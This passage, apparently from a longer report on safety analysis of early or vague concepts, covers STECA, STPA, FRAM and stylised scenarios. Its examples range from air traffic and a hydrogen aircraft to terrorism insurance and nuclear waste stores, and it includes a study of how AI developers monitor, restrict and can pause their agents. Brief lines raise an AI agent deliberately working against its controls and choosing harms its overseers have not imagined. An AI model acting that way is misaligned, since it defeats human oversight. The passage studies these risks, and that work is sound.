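That defence is fair for the severity rating, because people who know the town can tell that a flooded substation would be worse than a wet lawn before anyone has designed the store. It is weaker for likelihood, which depends on the design, and it does not justify the column of causes. It also assumes that the fuller analysis will arrive in time to influence the main decisions, which the 1984 estimate gives reason to doubt.

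### Turning a document into a control model

*Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* (Fleming, 2015), an MIT doctoral thesis supervised by Leveson, introduced an alternative called Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA). Like STPA, STECA treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, whether or not any part has broken. It adds a procedure for turning ordinary prose into a model of who controls what. Fleming and Leveson consider STPA more useful once a project has more design detail.

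They applied it to Trajectory-Based Operations, a concept that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to modernise air traffic. At the time, ground control directed aircraft by issuing clearances, with relatively little automation. Under the concept, each aircraft would follow an agreed trajectory from one airport gate to the next, which would specify its position in three dimensions over time. Software would compute the trajectories.

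As in STPA, the analyst begins by identifying losses, hazards and safety constraints, none of which requires a design. The losses are deaths and destroyed aircraft. The hazards include two aircraft coming too close together, an aircraft going out of control, and an aircraft flying into the ground while under control. The analyst then turns hazards into safety constraints that rule them out, for example that aircraft en route must stay at least five nautical miles apart.

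Next, the analyst reads the concept of operations passage by passage and places each subject in a control loop. The loop has four roles: a controller decides what to do, an actuator turns the decision into physical action, the controlled process responds, and a sensor reports the result to the controller. Fleming and Leveson demonstrate this on a passage about conformance monitoring, which checks how closely an aircraft keeps to its trajectory.

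| What the analyst asks | Answer for the passage on conformance monitoring |
|---|---|
| What is the main subject or source of action? | The conformance monitor |
| Which of the four roles does it have? | Sensor |
| Which of that role's tasks does it perform? | Two of the three on the list, which are sending continuous measurements, sending data in discrete steps, and combining measurements |
| Why does it belong there? | The analyst writes a short justification |

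The rest of the passage fills in the loop on board the aircraft. The pilot's function is the controller and the aircraft is the controlled process. The altimeter and the flight management computer supply the measurements, and the controller's picture of the situation consists of position, height and time. Because monitoring takes place "both in the aircraft and on the ground", the analyst has to draw a separate loop for the ground. After going through the whole document, the analyst joins the loops into a hierarchy.

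The model is then ready for three kinds of check:

- **Completeness of each loop.** A controller needs a proper goal, a way to act on the process and feedback about what the process is doing. The town's plan would fail this check at once, since nobody has decided how the controller will learn the water level.
- **Gaps and conflicts in responsibilities.** Someone or something must be responsible for each safety constraint, and no other goal in the system should work against it.
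- **Coordination.** When several controllers affect the same process, they may give inconsistent commands, or each may hold a different picture of what is happening.

In the air traffic concept, ground control would negotiate trajectories with both the flight crew and the airline's operations staff, so an aircraft could receive approved trajectories from two sources. The planners could write rules to keep the two negotiations consistent, but Fleming and Leveson suggest that changing the control structure may be simpler and more effective. For example, the airline could stop negotiating once a flight is active and from then on only exchange information about it. This would make the rules unnecessary, and at the concept stage it takes only one change to a diagram.

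### When ground control has two duties

The most detailed example concerns a conflict between two responsibilities. Ground control must keep aircraft apart and, under the new concept, must also keep them on their trajectories. The analyst first checks that someone is responsible for separation, and finds that ground control is. The analyst then looks for any action that would keep aircraft on their trajectories but fail to keep them apart.

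At first sight no such action exists, because well-planned trajectories should keep aircraft apart. Suppose two parallel trajectories are seven nautical miles apart and each aircraft may stray up to one mile from its own. As long as both comply, the distance between them is at least

7 − 1 − 1 = 5 nautical miles

which is the required minimum. Keeping aircraft on their trajectories and keeping them apart look like the same job.

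Now suppose aircraft B has drifted four miles towards aircraft A's trajectory and is three miles from that trajectory. A has moved three miles off its trajectory, away from B, to avoid a storm. The two are six miles apart, which is safe. Ground control sees that A is off course and tells it to return. A obeys, and its deviation disappears from the screen, but it is three miles from B.

No part of the system has failed, and ground control has carried out one of its duties as instructed, so an FMEA table would have no row for this. The flight crew could face the same conflict, because under the concept of operations pilots are also expected to return to the trajectory after a deviation.

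Fleming and Leveson derive several requirements from this one scenario:

- Ground control should not send an aircraft back to its trajectory if the trajectory has a conflict and the system cannot produce a new one within a set time. They leave the time as "TBD", meaning "to be determined".
- Separation takes priority over conformance in all procedures, algorithms and displays.
- If both alerts occur at once, the separation alert must be more prominent.
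- A crew that intends to leave its trajectory must tell ground control and explain why.

These requirements are specific enough to design a screen around, although the analysts started with a document that described no screen. The analysis shows that the conflict can happen but not how often it would, which depends on traffic, weather and how often aircraft stray.

### Comparison with an expert team

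Fleming and Leveson were able to compare STECA with traditional practice because a government safety team had already done a preliminary hazard analysis of Trajectory-Based Operations.

| Subject | Expert team | STECA |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Generic causes such as a coding error, with "extensive testing" as a remedy | Detailed requirements for what the software must do to prevent the hazard |
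| Operators | "Human error" by ground control | Conflicting goals, missing information and confusing displays |
| Interactions between parts | None | Conflicts between duties and between sources of commands |

STECA also treats a gap in the concept as a result. An analyst who assumes that ground control will always give priority to separation is probably right about what the designers intend, but the designers may then never learn that they need to write the rule down. If the analyst records the gap instead, the designers can close it.

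The comparison is less conclusive than it looks in the table. Fleming created STECA, and he and Leveson chose the examples and made the comparison. Their published sample also compares two different hazards. The experts' row is about ground control entering the wrong data while negotiating a change of trajectory, and STECA's row is about the conflict between conformance and separation. A project would want to know about both. The experts also listed five safeguards against the data error, including the onboard collision-avoidance system and the pilot's chance to reject the change.

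One of those five safeguards was conformance monitoring. The experts counted it as protection, and it probably would catch some data errors, but the STECA analysis found that the pressure to conform can itself bring aircraft too close together. This is the best evidence in the comparison because both analyses covered this function and a reader can follow the reasoning without trusting either side. Independent teams would need to apply both methods to a new concept to show how often STECA finds problems like this.

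### A hydrogen aircraft

More recently, engineers at Cranfield Aerospace Solutions, a British company, used STPA on a hydrogen fuel cell propulsion system that the company is fitting to an existing small aircraft, the Britten-Norman Islander. *Application Of STPA In Development of a Fuel Cell Propulsion System* (Machado, Tsei et al., 2025) describes how they started with a control structure for the conceptual stage and then made one for the development stage.

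A fuel cell takes time to increase its power, which was a problem because a pilot who breaks off a landing and climbs away needs full power almost immediately. European rules for engines allow five seconds to go from 15% to 95% of rated thrust. The engineers also considered rejected take-offs, in which the aircraft has to stop before the end of the runway.

The analysis modelled four controllers: the pilot, a unit that reads the position of the power levers, the propulsion system and the pilot's display. It then examined two commands, the pilot's movement of the levers and the signal from the lever unit to the propulsion system. It identified eight unsafe commands by considering how each of the two could be missing, wrong, badly timed or cut short.

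Machado and colleagues wrote "TBD" for numbers nobody had settled, as Fleming and Leveson had done. These include how quickly the pilot must decide to climb away and how quickly the aircraft must slow down. The placeholder lets an analyst state the form of a requirement before anyone knows its value. From "The signal must arrive within TBD seconds", designers already know that they have a delay to measure and limit.

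The study produced seven safety requirements. One requires two measuring channels on each power lever, or a comparison between readings, so that the unit does not misread the lever's position. Another requires the display to warn the pilot when the power from the fuel cell does not match the lever. The traditional approach had produced the five-second limit, the need to clear a 50-foot obstacle and reliability targets. Machado and colleagues accept that the traditional approach could also have produced functional requirements like theirs, but only later, when more information was available and the changes might have affected the design.

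This claim is more modest and easier to believe than Leveson and Thomas's report in the STPA handbook that STPA found many causes the older methods missed altogether. Even so, the seven requirements are uneven. Two of them mostly restate the goal, since they require the pilot's input to be "enough" for the aircraft to clear the obstacle or stop on the runway. None of them limits the delay inside the fuel cell, which was the original problem, so the project still depends on the traditional five-second rule to limit it. The concept was also fairly advanced, with a named lever unit and a low-voltage power supply. The case supports using STPA before a design is finished, but it does not test the method on anything as open as the air traffic concept.

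### Writing the missing document for an AI developer

AI companies do not publish a concept of operations for their internal use of AI agents, so Carlucci and colleagues, who studied the risk of losing control over such agents, wrote one for a generic developer. They combined the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with risk reports, system cards (company documents about a model's tests and behaviour) and the relevant laws. Their concept of operations describes how the developer protects sensitive resources, monitors and restricts its agents, reviews their code and handles incidents.

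The STECA analysis has two passes that use different evidence. The first pass uses only company documents and laws in force, which describe how control should work. It excludes proposed laws because they do not yet bind anyone. The analysts build the control model from this material and work out what must be true for the model to make sense. They mark any parts of the governance structure that are missing.

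The first pass produced a model with 15 controllers: five AI systems, four pieces of infrastructure and six human roles. Each of its 21 rows lists a controller, a command, the process the command acts on and the feedback the controller receives. In one complete row, human reviewers approve or reject changes to the company's code, and their feedback is the content of the change, an AI reviewer's comments and test results. In an incomplete row, an executive-level safety officer can authorise temporary internal use of an AI model before a full audit, but the sources specify no feedback about what happens next.

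Checking the model gave about 50 separate items of incompleteness or inconsistency. The sources describe monitoring and technical restrictions in some detail, so most of the items there ask whether a known control is adequate, for example whether there are enough human reviewers for the volume of changes. They contain much less about who sets policies and coordinates the controls. Four actions have no named person or team to carry them out:

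| Action without a named executor | What the sources do specify |
|---|---|
| Maintain the policy on which sensitive resources a deployed model may use | The model's access can expand over time |
| Assess catastrophic risk from internal use and prepare quarterly summaries | California's SB 53 requires both |
| Pause, restrict or reroute the use of a model | The company has some ability to do this if its confidence in the model falls |
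| Report safety incidents to the regulator | SB 53 sets a deadline of 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat |

The sources name the mechanisms that limit access, permit or block commands, test code and confine agents to restricted environments, but they do not specify who writes the policy that each mechanism enforces. A restriction can work perfectly and still enforce an outdated policy. Reviewers who look at one change at a time may not notice that many small exceptions have added up to a large one.

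Carlucci and colleagues also found that the safety officer has explicit authority to expand a model's use before an audit is complete, but they found no named counterpart with the authority to reduce it.

In the second pass, the analysts compare the requirements from the first pass with evidence about practice, such as research on company operations, investigative journalism and whistleblower accounts. They mark each requirement "evidenced" if the evidence supports it, "violated" if the evidence contradicts it, and "unknown" if there is too little evidence to decide. For example, one requirement might be that somebody must keep the access policy up to date. The analysts would mark it evidenced if a credible account described a team that reviews the policy every month, and violated if an account described a policy that nobody had owned for a year. Without either, they would mark it unknown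 and ask the company to disclose who owns the policy.

The second pass never changes the model, so a newspaper story about one company can't become part of the official structure of a generic company. Readers can also accept the model and dispute a verdict, or the other way round.

### Late commands and gradual drift

STECA can identify responsibilities that nobody owns, but an organisation can still lose control when every task has an owner. Carlucci and colleagues used two more methods to study how this might happen.

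The STPA uses a simpler model with three controllers: the company's safety and security oversight, its software engineers and the AI agent. One of the eight hazards is that the safeguards no longer match what the AI model can do. The corresponding constraint is that the safeguards must always be at least as strong as the AI model's abilities require. If the company detects a mismatch, it must either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the AI model.

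One unsafe command under this hazard is a stop order given to the agent after the harm has occurred. This could happen because the people responsible recognise the problem but have to follow a slow approval procedure, or because the warning reaches them late. The water tank had the same problem when the operator needed four minutes to reach the tap and the alarm gave only two minutes' warning. A review that only confirmed that a stop command existed would miss this problem.

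The other method was the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which analysts use to study how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to an accident. They describe the work as a set of functions and record how the output of one affects another, for example by starting it, supplying a resource or setting its rules. They then consider what happens when several functions vary at the same time, each within acceptable limits.

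Suppose the tank's alarm normally gives the operator six minutes' warning, and the walk to the tap takes four. Someone raises the sensor slightly to avoid nuisance alarms, which shortens the warning by a minute. Higher mains pressure shortens it by another minute, and building work adds a minute to the walk. Any one of these changes would leave a minute to spare. With all three, the operator has four minutes for a five-minute walk, and the tank overflows although nobody has made an unreasonable decision.

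Carlucci and colleagues modelled the AI company with six functions. Four cover the daily work of developing software with the agent, generating code, adding it to the shared codebase, and monitoring the agent. The other two provide the infrastructure and set the policies. The policy function affects all four operational functions, so if it becomes more permissive, safeguards that looked independent weaken together. For example, staff may accumulate exceptions to the rules while the number of code changes grows and the review requirements stay the same.

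In a second pattern, the company upgrades its model and the agent's behaviour changes overnight, but staff have calibrated the monitoring to the previous model. In the remaining two, reviewers lose some independence because the agent's earlier work, or its explanation of a change, shapes how they judge its code. Carlucci and colleagues discarded two other candidate patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the controls they had assumed, and the other because it turned out to be ordinary software quality management.

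The FRAM results need more caution than the others. The method depends on observing how people actually work, but the analysts only had documents about how people are supposed to work. It also assumes that variation comes from people and machines working toward their intended goals in imperfect conditions, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately works against its controls. FRAM normally treats technology as fairly consistent, an assumption the analysts had to set aside for AI agents.

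The methods still complement one another. STECA identified policies without a known owner, and FRAM described how such policies might drift. Carlucci and colleagues recommend running STECA first, then STPA and then FRAM, although they ran all three in parallel.

A company could close many of the STECA and STPA gaps by disclosing a better description of its control structure, but checking for drift would require regular figures, such as the time from an alert to a response or the number and age of exceptions. Since some of these figures could reveal security weaknesses, Carlucci and colleagues propose publishing only aggregated or redacted versions and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence.

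### Silence in public documents

One objection is that a company may have assigned a task without telling the public. Carlucci and colleagues accept that the governance loops may well exist in practice, and write that their finding concerns only the public record.

A recorded gap therefore means something different here than it did in air traffic. Fleming analysed a concept that its planners were still developing, so a missing rule could be a decision that nobody had made, which was a reason to change the design. The AI companies already use their agents, and somebody presumably files their incident reports, so a gap in the AI study is a reason to ask the company for the missing information.

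How much the silence matters depends on the task. Carlucci and colleagues particularly emphasise risk assessments and quarterly summaries, because the law requires them and outsiders should therefore be able to verify them. That is a good reason to expect evidence that the work is done, but a weaker reason to expect a job title, since a law can impose a duty on a company and let it choose who performs it. The case for expecting a job title is stronger for the authority to pause a model, because outsiders can't tell whether the company could act quickly unless they know that someone has the power to decide.

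For the same reason, the total of about 50 items should not serve as a score. It counts missing owners together with doubts about whether a well-documented control is fast enough or has enough staff. A company that publishes a detailed account of its monitoring gives analysts more to question than one that publishes a single paragraph. Counting an "unknown" as a failure would make this worse by treating a lack of evidence as a finding about the company's practice.

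A model of a generic company may combine one developer's monitoring system with another's safety officer, so a mismatch between them may not exist at any real company. Carlucci and colleagues warn against reading their results as claims about a particular developer. They suggest a company could repeat the procedure with its own control structure and data.

### Different analysts, different models

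Carlucci and colleagues themselves raise the other objection, that another team would have drawn a different model. They regard this as normal for qualitative safety methods, which they argue make an analyst's judgements open to inspection but do not remove them.

Their drafts show how much the totals depend on these judgements. They removed several controllers that duplicated or split the responsibilities of others, and they merged one row of the model into the row on catastrophic risk. If they had kept that row separate, the model would have had 22 rows and perhaps five actions without a named executor.

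Language models also influenced the results. The team used one to help read the concept of operations and check findings against the sources. For STPA, they used one model to generate ways unsafe commands could arise and another to group them, and they also used a language model to generate candidate patterns for FRAM. The team reviewed the output of the STECA work themselves, but they warn that this kind of help can skew which scenarios people consider. They advise treating the STPA scenarios and FRAM patterns as candidates, not a complete list.

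Some findings depend less than others on who does the analysis. Anyone can check whether the same documents name a person or team with the authority to pause a model. Predicting whether reviewers will gradually lose their independence requires interpretation, and two careful teams could easily disagree.

The reported asymmetry between expanding and reducing the use of a model is smaller than the summary of the finding suggests, and readers can discover this only because Carlucci and colleagues published every row of the analysis. One row gives the safety officer the power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment as part of decisions about scaling, so a named person can restrict deployment in at least some circumstances. No one is assigned the narrower power to pull back a model already in use when confidence in it falls, which is still an important gap.

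## Replacing a vague scenario with fully specified ones

Analysts who use STECA leave missing details blank and report the gaps. The opposite strategy is to stipulate every missing detail, such as a date, a place or a quantity, and run the analysis as if it were known. The resulting fully specified case is called a stylised scenario. It is fixed by convention and stands in for a range of futures nobody can describe, so its author need not believe that events will happen that way. Since everyone knows the details are invented, the difficulty is deciding what the results can be used for.

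### A car bomb in Atlanta

Under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, the federal government pays part of insurers' losses after a terrorist attack. Insurers usually predict losses from past claims, but there have been too few large attacks for that. So every year since 2017, the US Treasury has described an imaginary attack to insurers and asked what they would have to pay.

"How much would a terrorist attack cost?" is too vague to answer, since the attack could break one window or contaminate a city. The 2024 request, known as a data call, asked instead about a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues reproduce the text at the start of *Dark Speculation*. Each detail gives an insurer something to work with:

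| Stipulated detail | What an insurer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 19 September 2023, 11:00 a.m. | Look up the policies in force that day and assume that staff are at work |
| The corner of Central Avenue SW and Upper Alabama Street, with coordinates | Find the insured buildings nearby |
| 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of caesium-137 | Estimate the blast damage and the contamination |
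| Wind from the southwest at 5–10 miles per hour, spreading the caesium about 10 kilometres across a 90-degree quadrant | Draw the affected area on a map |
| Workers' compensation limited to medical expenses, for every employee in that area | Calculate the claims without predicting who falls ill |

The date had already passed when insurers received the question, so they did not have to guess which policies they would hold. The affected area is a quarter circle with a 10-kilometre radius, or about 79 square kilometres.

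The answers added up to about $10.1 billion. Captive insurers, which companies own to insure themselves, would pay out $5.8 billion, larger ordinary insurers $3.6 billion and foreign insurers $0.7 billion. The government would cover about $4.5 billion of this, nearly all for the captives. The larger insurers would receive nothing, because their losses would stay below the deductible each insurer must bear.

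The total leaves out small insurers, whom the Treasury excused from answering. It also leaves out liability claims, because nobody could reasonably predict whom the victims would sue. Such claims made up an estimated 12% of the losses from the attacks of 11 September 2001.

In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the Treasury's exercise includes a scenario (the attack) and its damage but no probability. The Treasury doesn't need one, because the exercise is meant to show how its own rules would divide a large loss between insurers and the government.

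Even for that purpose, one scenario can mislead. In the data calls of 2023 to 2025, which imagined attacks on Las Vegas, Atlanta and Newark, captive and foreign insurers would have received federal money and the larger ordinary insurers none. That pattern did not hold in the 2026 data call, which described a combined physical and cyber attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia. According to the U.S. Treasury's 2026 report on the programme, that attack would cost insurers about $14.6 billion, mostly from the cyber damage, and the larger insurers would receive $1.1 billion in federal money. The Newark attack would have cost only about $1.5 billion.

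The 2026 report also includes a different kind of calculation, using a commercial-style modelling tool that supplies frequencies. The Treasury ran 10,000 simulations of a ransomware attack through an email provider on the customers of 23 small insurers. The losses were $51.6 million at the level expected once in 20 years and over $1.7 billion at the level expected once in 1,000 years. An insurer can use figures like these to set a premium. The Atlanta description alone cannot provide them, however detailed it is, because they depend on the tool's assumptions about how often attackers succeed.

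### Drilling into a nuclear waste store

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) is an underground store for radioactive waste in New Mexico. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 1998) describes the plant's safety assessment as a series of computer simulations of how much radioactive material could escape over 10,000 years. It could escape, for example, through a borehole that somebody drills into the store by accident. Nobody knows who will live in the area in 8,000 years, what they will look for underground or what tools they will have.

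American regulators settled these questions by rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Consideration of drilling events in performance assessments* (2006), analysts must assume that:

- the most severe human intrusion is accidental drilling for resources other than the waste and its barriers;
- boreholes appear at random times and places in the Delaware Basin, the region around the store;
- the rate of deep drilling is the total for all resources over the 100 years before the application;
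- drillers keep using present-day fluids, depths, diameters and seals, and seal the same share of their holes;
- natural processes gradually change how easily fluid moves through an old borehole.

These assumptions turn a question about distant societies into a short calculation. Suppose, with invented figures, that drillers made 100 deep holes in an area of 1,000 square kilometres over the past century. That is 0.001 holes per square kilometre per year, or 10 per square kilometre over 10,000 years. If the waste occupies 0.1 square kilometres, drillers will hit it once on average, and the chance of at least one hit is

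1 − e^(−1) = 0.63

The rule also specifies the size of the hole and how people seal it, so the simulations can estimate what each hit releases.

The rate depends on when the operator applies. If an oil boom doubles the number of holes in the record before the next application, the chance of a hit rises to 0.86, although analysts have learned nothing new about the year 9000. Under the rule, analysts also don't consider anything worse than accidental drilling. They leave out deliberate digging to recover the waste, and the effects of extracting a resource after drilling, such as by pumping in fluid to push out more oil.

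A critic could fairly call these assumptions arbitrary, but no research available today could replace them with facts about the distant future. Without a rule, the operator and its opponents could each choose a drilling rate that supported their own view of the store's safety. Fixing the assumptions beforehand prevents this and lets analysts compare two designs on equal terms. The assumptions may still be wrong, so passing the test means only that the store is safe enough if people go on drilling as they did in the past century.

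Regulators took a different approach for the proposed waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Code of Federal Regulations' *What are the circumstances of the human intrusion?* requires analysts to assume exactly one intrusion, in which people looking for groundwater drill straight through a degraded waste package into the aquifer below and do not seal the hole carefully. Analysts don't need to estimate a drilling rate, because the scenario already assumes that the drill hits a package. The analysis only tests how well the site limits the harm afterwards.

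| Stylised scenario | What analysts can calculate | What stays unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta car bomb | Insured losses and how the programme divides them | How likely such an attack is, and what a different one would cost |
| WIPP drilling | Chance and size of releases if past drilling continues | Whether people will drill that way, or dig for the waste itself |
| Yucca Mountain borehole | Releases after one direct hit | Whether a hit will happen, and what several hits would do |

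### Writing scenarios faster than disasters happen

The WIPP rule bases the future drilling rate on the past century's, which is reasonable for a convention but risky as a general habit. Carpenter and colleagues use Nassim Nicholas Taleb's term, the Lucretius problem, for this habit of inferring future risks only from past ones and so believing that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record. The record for AI is short, and the worst possible loss may grow as the systems gain abilities.

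Their remedy, which they call dark speculation, is to keep producing scenarios as specific as the Atlanta one and to have insurance underwriters quantify them. It relies on their division of catastrophes into observed, imagined and unimagined ones. In their model, an event can move from unimagined to imagined, and from either group to observed, but never back. Writing a scenario moves an event out of the unimagined group without anyone getting hurt, whereas people who only wait learn about the event after it has caused damage.

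The procedure is a loop:

1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit organisation or a government body, writes a detailed narrative of one catastrophe.
2. A group of underwriters estimates how likely the catastrophe is over a given period and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for catastrophes that really happen.
4. The agency combines all the estimates into one figure.
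5. The agency publishes the narrative and the numbers behind the figure.
6. The agency writes a new narrative, and the underwriters start again.

The Treasury's data call covers only half of step 2, since it asks insurers for the cost but not the likelihood.

A narrative lists the events in order, the people and machines involved, what each of them does and the surrounding circumstances. Carpenter and colleagues sketch one in which a terrorist uses an AI system to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. They want narratives to include a turning point, where a different action by a person or a machine would have prevented the disaster. One turning point in the subway narrative is the terrorist's request to the AI system. If the developer monitors for such requests, it can alert security agencies, which can check laboratories or warn passengers. A reader who distrusts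 the underwriters' numbers can still use the narrative to look for safeguards.

### What the imagined events add to the estimate

The analysis starts with the same simple insurance model as before, a compound Poisson model in which events arrive independently at a constant average rate. The total loss X(t) is the sum of the losses from all events by time t. With an average of λ events per year and an average loss of ξ per event, the expected loss per year is λ × ξ. For events on record, the analyst estimates λ by dividing the number of events by the number of years, and ξ by averaging the losses. Imagined events have no such records, so the underwriters supply both numbers.

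Carpenter and colleagues call the combined figure the process-knowable risk estimate. Leaving out gradual changes in risk, which speculation does not affect, it is

(sum of λ × ξ over observed kinds of event) + (sum of λ × ξ over imagined kinds)

Suppose, for example, that a company's AI system has caused two outages in ten years, and that scenario writers have described two larger accidents.

| Kind of event | Events per year | Average loss | Expected loss per year |
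|---|---|---|---|
| Outage (observed) | 0.2 | $50 million | $10 million |
| Regional power failure (imagined) | 0.01 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Collapse of a national payment system (imagined) | 0.001 | $20 billion | $20 million |

The combined estimate is $40 million a year, against $10 million from the record alone. An analyst who does no organised speculation may still have some idea of the larger accidents, so Carpenter and colleagues let that analyst detect a share π of each imagined risk. The analyst's estimate then differs from the combined one by

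(π − 1) × λ × ξ

for each imagined kind of event, which is negative whenever π is below 1. If π is 0.25 for both accidents, the difference is −0.75 × $30 million, or −$22.5 million, and the analyst arrives at $17.5 million.

The analyst also underestimates how much losses can vary from year to year. If every event costs exactly the average for its kind, this variation, measured by the standard deviation of the annual loss, is about $22 million for the outages alone and about $640 million for all three kinds of event together. Almost all of the increase comes from the payment system. If the underwriters' figures are right, an insurer that looked only at the record would hold far too little money for a bad year.

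Carpenter and colleagues also find that if the analyst's share π grows over time, as people outside the procedure get better at anticipating trouble, the advantage of organised speculation is greatest in the early rounds. They recommend continuing as long as the next scenario is worth more than it costs to write and underwrite. Its worth includes better estimates, ideas for safeguards and the value of keeping options open.

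### Whether the combined estimate is more accurate

Carpenter and colleagues call the analyst's shortfall a "bias", but they measure it against their own combined estimate rather than the true risk. The combined estimate has to be larger because it includes everything the analyst counts and more, so its size does not prove that it is closer to the true risk.

Suppose the underwriters are right about everything except the payment system, which collapses once in 10,000 years instead of once in 1,000. The true expected loss is then $22 million a year. The combined estimate of $40 million is $18 million too high, while the analyst's $17.5 million is $4.5 million too low. Even the $10 million from the record alone is closer than the combined estimate, at $12 million too low.

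The claimed improvement therefore depends largely on the quality of the underwriting. Carpenter and colleagues concede that estimates for a catastrophe that has not happened cannot be checked against reality. They allow for errors in the estimated losses but assume that these average out to zero, which would make the estimate noisier without biasing it. A mistaken belief shared by the underwriters would bias the estimate, and further rounds would not remove that bias.

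The model makes several other assumptions:

- Nobody forgets an event once someone has observed or imagined it, and the narrative contains all the information an underwriter needs.
- The analyst who does not speculate never estimates an imagined risk better than the underwriters do.
- Events arrive independently at a steady rate. Real attacks may come in bursts after someone discovers a new weakness, and damage to a power grid can spread to banks.
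- Scenario writers and underwriters work separately, and neither group learns from the other between rounds.

Carpenter and colleagues think that the case for speculation still holds if risks are correlated, and that the model could be adjusted for this. They also argue that having biased scenario writers is better than having none, as long as they keep producing new scenarios. The payment-system example shows that this depends on the numbers attached to the scenarios, because a new scenario with a wildly exaggerated frequency can make the total less accurate.

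Separating writers from underwriters is meant to guard against such exaggeration. People who write about catastrophes have reason to make them vivid, but a sceptical underwriter can assign a vivid story a frequency close to zero. This works only if the underwriters stay calm. If they are as alarmed as the writers, an inflated estimate may lead a regulator to ban a technology. In the model, such a ban is more likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute the inflated one.

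Publishing narratives is also a problem because terrorists can read them, and an AI system that works against its overseers could avoid whatever they have prepared for and choose something they have not imagined. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios private, though this makes it harder for organisations to learn from one another. Their loop includes publishing every narrative in step 5, so anyone who ran it would have to decide which ones to withhold.

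Nobody has yet shown that the full loop works on a real case. Carpenter and colleagues derive their results from the model and use the Atlanta and subway narratives as illustrations, without underwriters' estimates of how often such events would happen. They write that the best way to refute the idea is to try it and see whether it is useless. The Treasury's data calls show that insurers can estimate the cost of a stipulated attack, but none of those attacks has happened, so even the cost estimates can't be checked against actual losses.

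### The price of detail

More detail makes a loss easier to calculate and a scenario less likely. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

because every case in which both happen is also a case in which A happens. "A bomb in Atlanta on a Tuesday" cannot be more probable than "a bomb in Atlanta".

People often judge a detailed scenario to be more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then suspend relations. The second group gave a higher probability on average, although its scenario was a special case of the first group's. The invasion supplied a reason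 for the break, which made the scenario easier to believe.

The causes and turning points that make a scenario narrative useful also make it persuasive, which is awkward for scenario writers. This persuasiveness is a particular danger for underwriters who read one detailed narrative at a time and have nothing to compare it with.

Detail can also cause the opposite error. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of a radioactive car bomb in some large American city is 1 in 1,000 per year. If the city is Atlanta in one case out of 50, and the bomb goes off at the stipulated corner in one Atlanta case out of 200, the annual probability is

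0.001 × 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0000001

or one in ten million, before anyone fixes the day or the wind. Multiplied by the loss of $10.1 billion, this gives an expected loss of about $1,000 a year, as if the danger were trivial. But a bomb one street away would cause much the same damage. If the Atlanta loss is typical of large cities, the expected loss from such bombs is 0.001 × $10.1 billion, or $10.1 million a year, which is ten thousand times as much.

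The underwriter can avoid this mistake by calculating the loss from the detailed case and assigning the frequency to the whole class of events it represents. The entries in Kaplan and Garrick's list are such classes. Someone still has to check that the case is typical, and the large differences between the Treasury's four imaginary attacks show that one case may not be enough.

Carpenter and colleagues ask which details of a narrative are sufficient for estimating its severity and frequency, but do not settle the question. In their model, a longer narrative costs more to write, and its only statistical benefit is a less noisy loss estimate. Under their cost formula, a narrative with ten events costs about a third more to write than one with five, although they accept that the true cost could rise faster. The model does not account for each added event making the narrative less probable.

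### Adding up the variants

Several detailed scenarios can together reveal something about the vague one they replace. Take the vague scenario "the town's water store floods a building in its first year". An analyst writes ten variants, each with a different cause of the first flood, and gives each a probability of 0.1%. Since the first flood has only one cause in this list, no two variants can both happen. The probability of the vague scenario is therefore

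P(flood) = 10 × 0.001 + P(first flood has some other cause) = 0.01 + P(other)

The chance of a flood is at least 1%. There is no useful upper limit, because P(other) could be anything from 0 to 0.99. Adding an eleventh variant with a probability of 0.1% raises the minimum to 1.1% but still sets no useful maximum. The analyst needs a separate argument about the unlisted causes to set one, and the result will usually be a range of probabilities.

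The minimum is valid only if every variant counts as a case of the vague scenario, which requires a clear definition of "floods a building", and no two variants can both come true. If all ten could come true in the same flood, adding their probabilities would count that flood ten times, and the justified minimum might be only 0.1%.

The sum is also a check on the estimates. If vivid writing leads people to give each of the ten variants a 15% chance, the total is 150%, which is impossible. An underwriter who saw only one variant would have no reason to doubt the 15%.

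### Choosing which variants to write

An analyst could go on inventing floods for years, so there has to be some way of choosing. Morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s, does this by listing the options on each dimension of a problem and removing the combinations that are inconsistent. For the town's water store, the analyst might start with three dimensions:

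| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Type of store | Roof tank; covered reservoir |
| Control of filling | Mechanical float valve; computer-controlled pump |
| Who responds at night | Nobody; a caretaker on site; a remote control room |

There are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations. A remote control room cannot operate a purely mechanical valve, which rules out two. The town would not pay a caretaker to sit beside a roof tank all night, which rules out two more and leaves eight.

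The analyst does not need to write all eight scenarios, because three can cover every option at least once: a roof tank with a float valve and nobody on duty, a reservoir with a float valve and a caretaker, and a reservoir with a computer-controlled pump and a remote control room. Without the table, the analyst might have written three variations of the same stuck-valve scenario.

In larger problems, analysts check pairs of options instead of whole combinations. Six dimensions with four options each produce 4,096 combinations but only 240 pairs, and crossing out one impossible pair removes every combination that contains it. If the options on each dimension are mutually exclusive, the combinations are too, so their probabilities can be added.

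The method has limits that matter for vague scenarios. It cannot supply a dimension nobody listed, such as whether the store sits beside an electricity substation, and it gives no probabilities. The analyst may also cross out a combination merely because it has never happened, which would bring back the Lucretius problem. This makes the "no caretaker beside a roof tank" exclusion weaker than the one about the mechanical valve, because it relies on a guess about the town's budget that a council could prove wrong. Each surviving combination is also only a setting, so somebody still has to write the events that lead to the flood.

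### What the European code asks for

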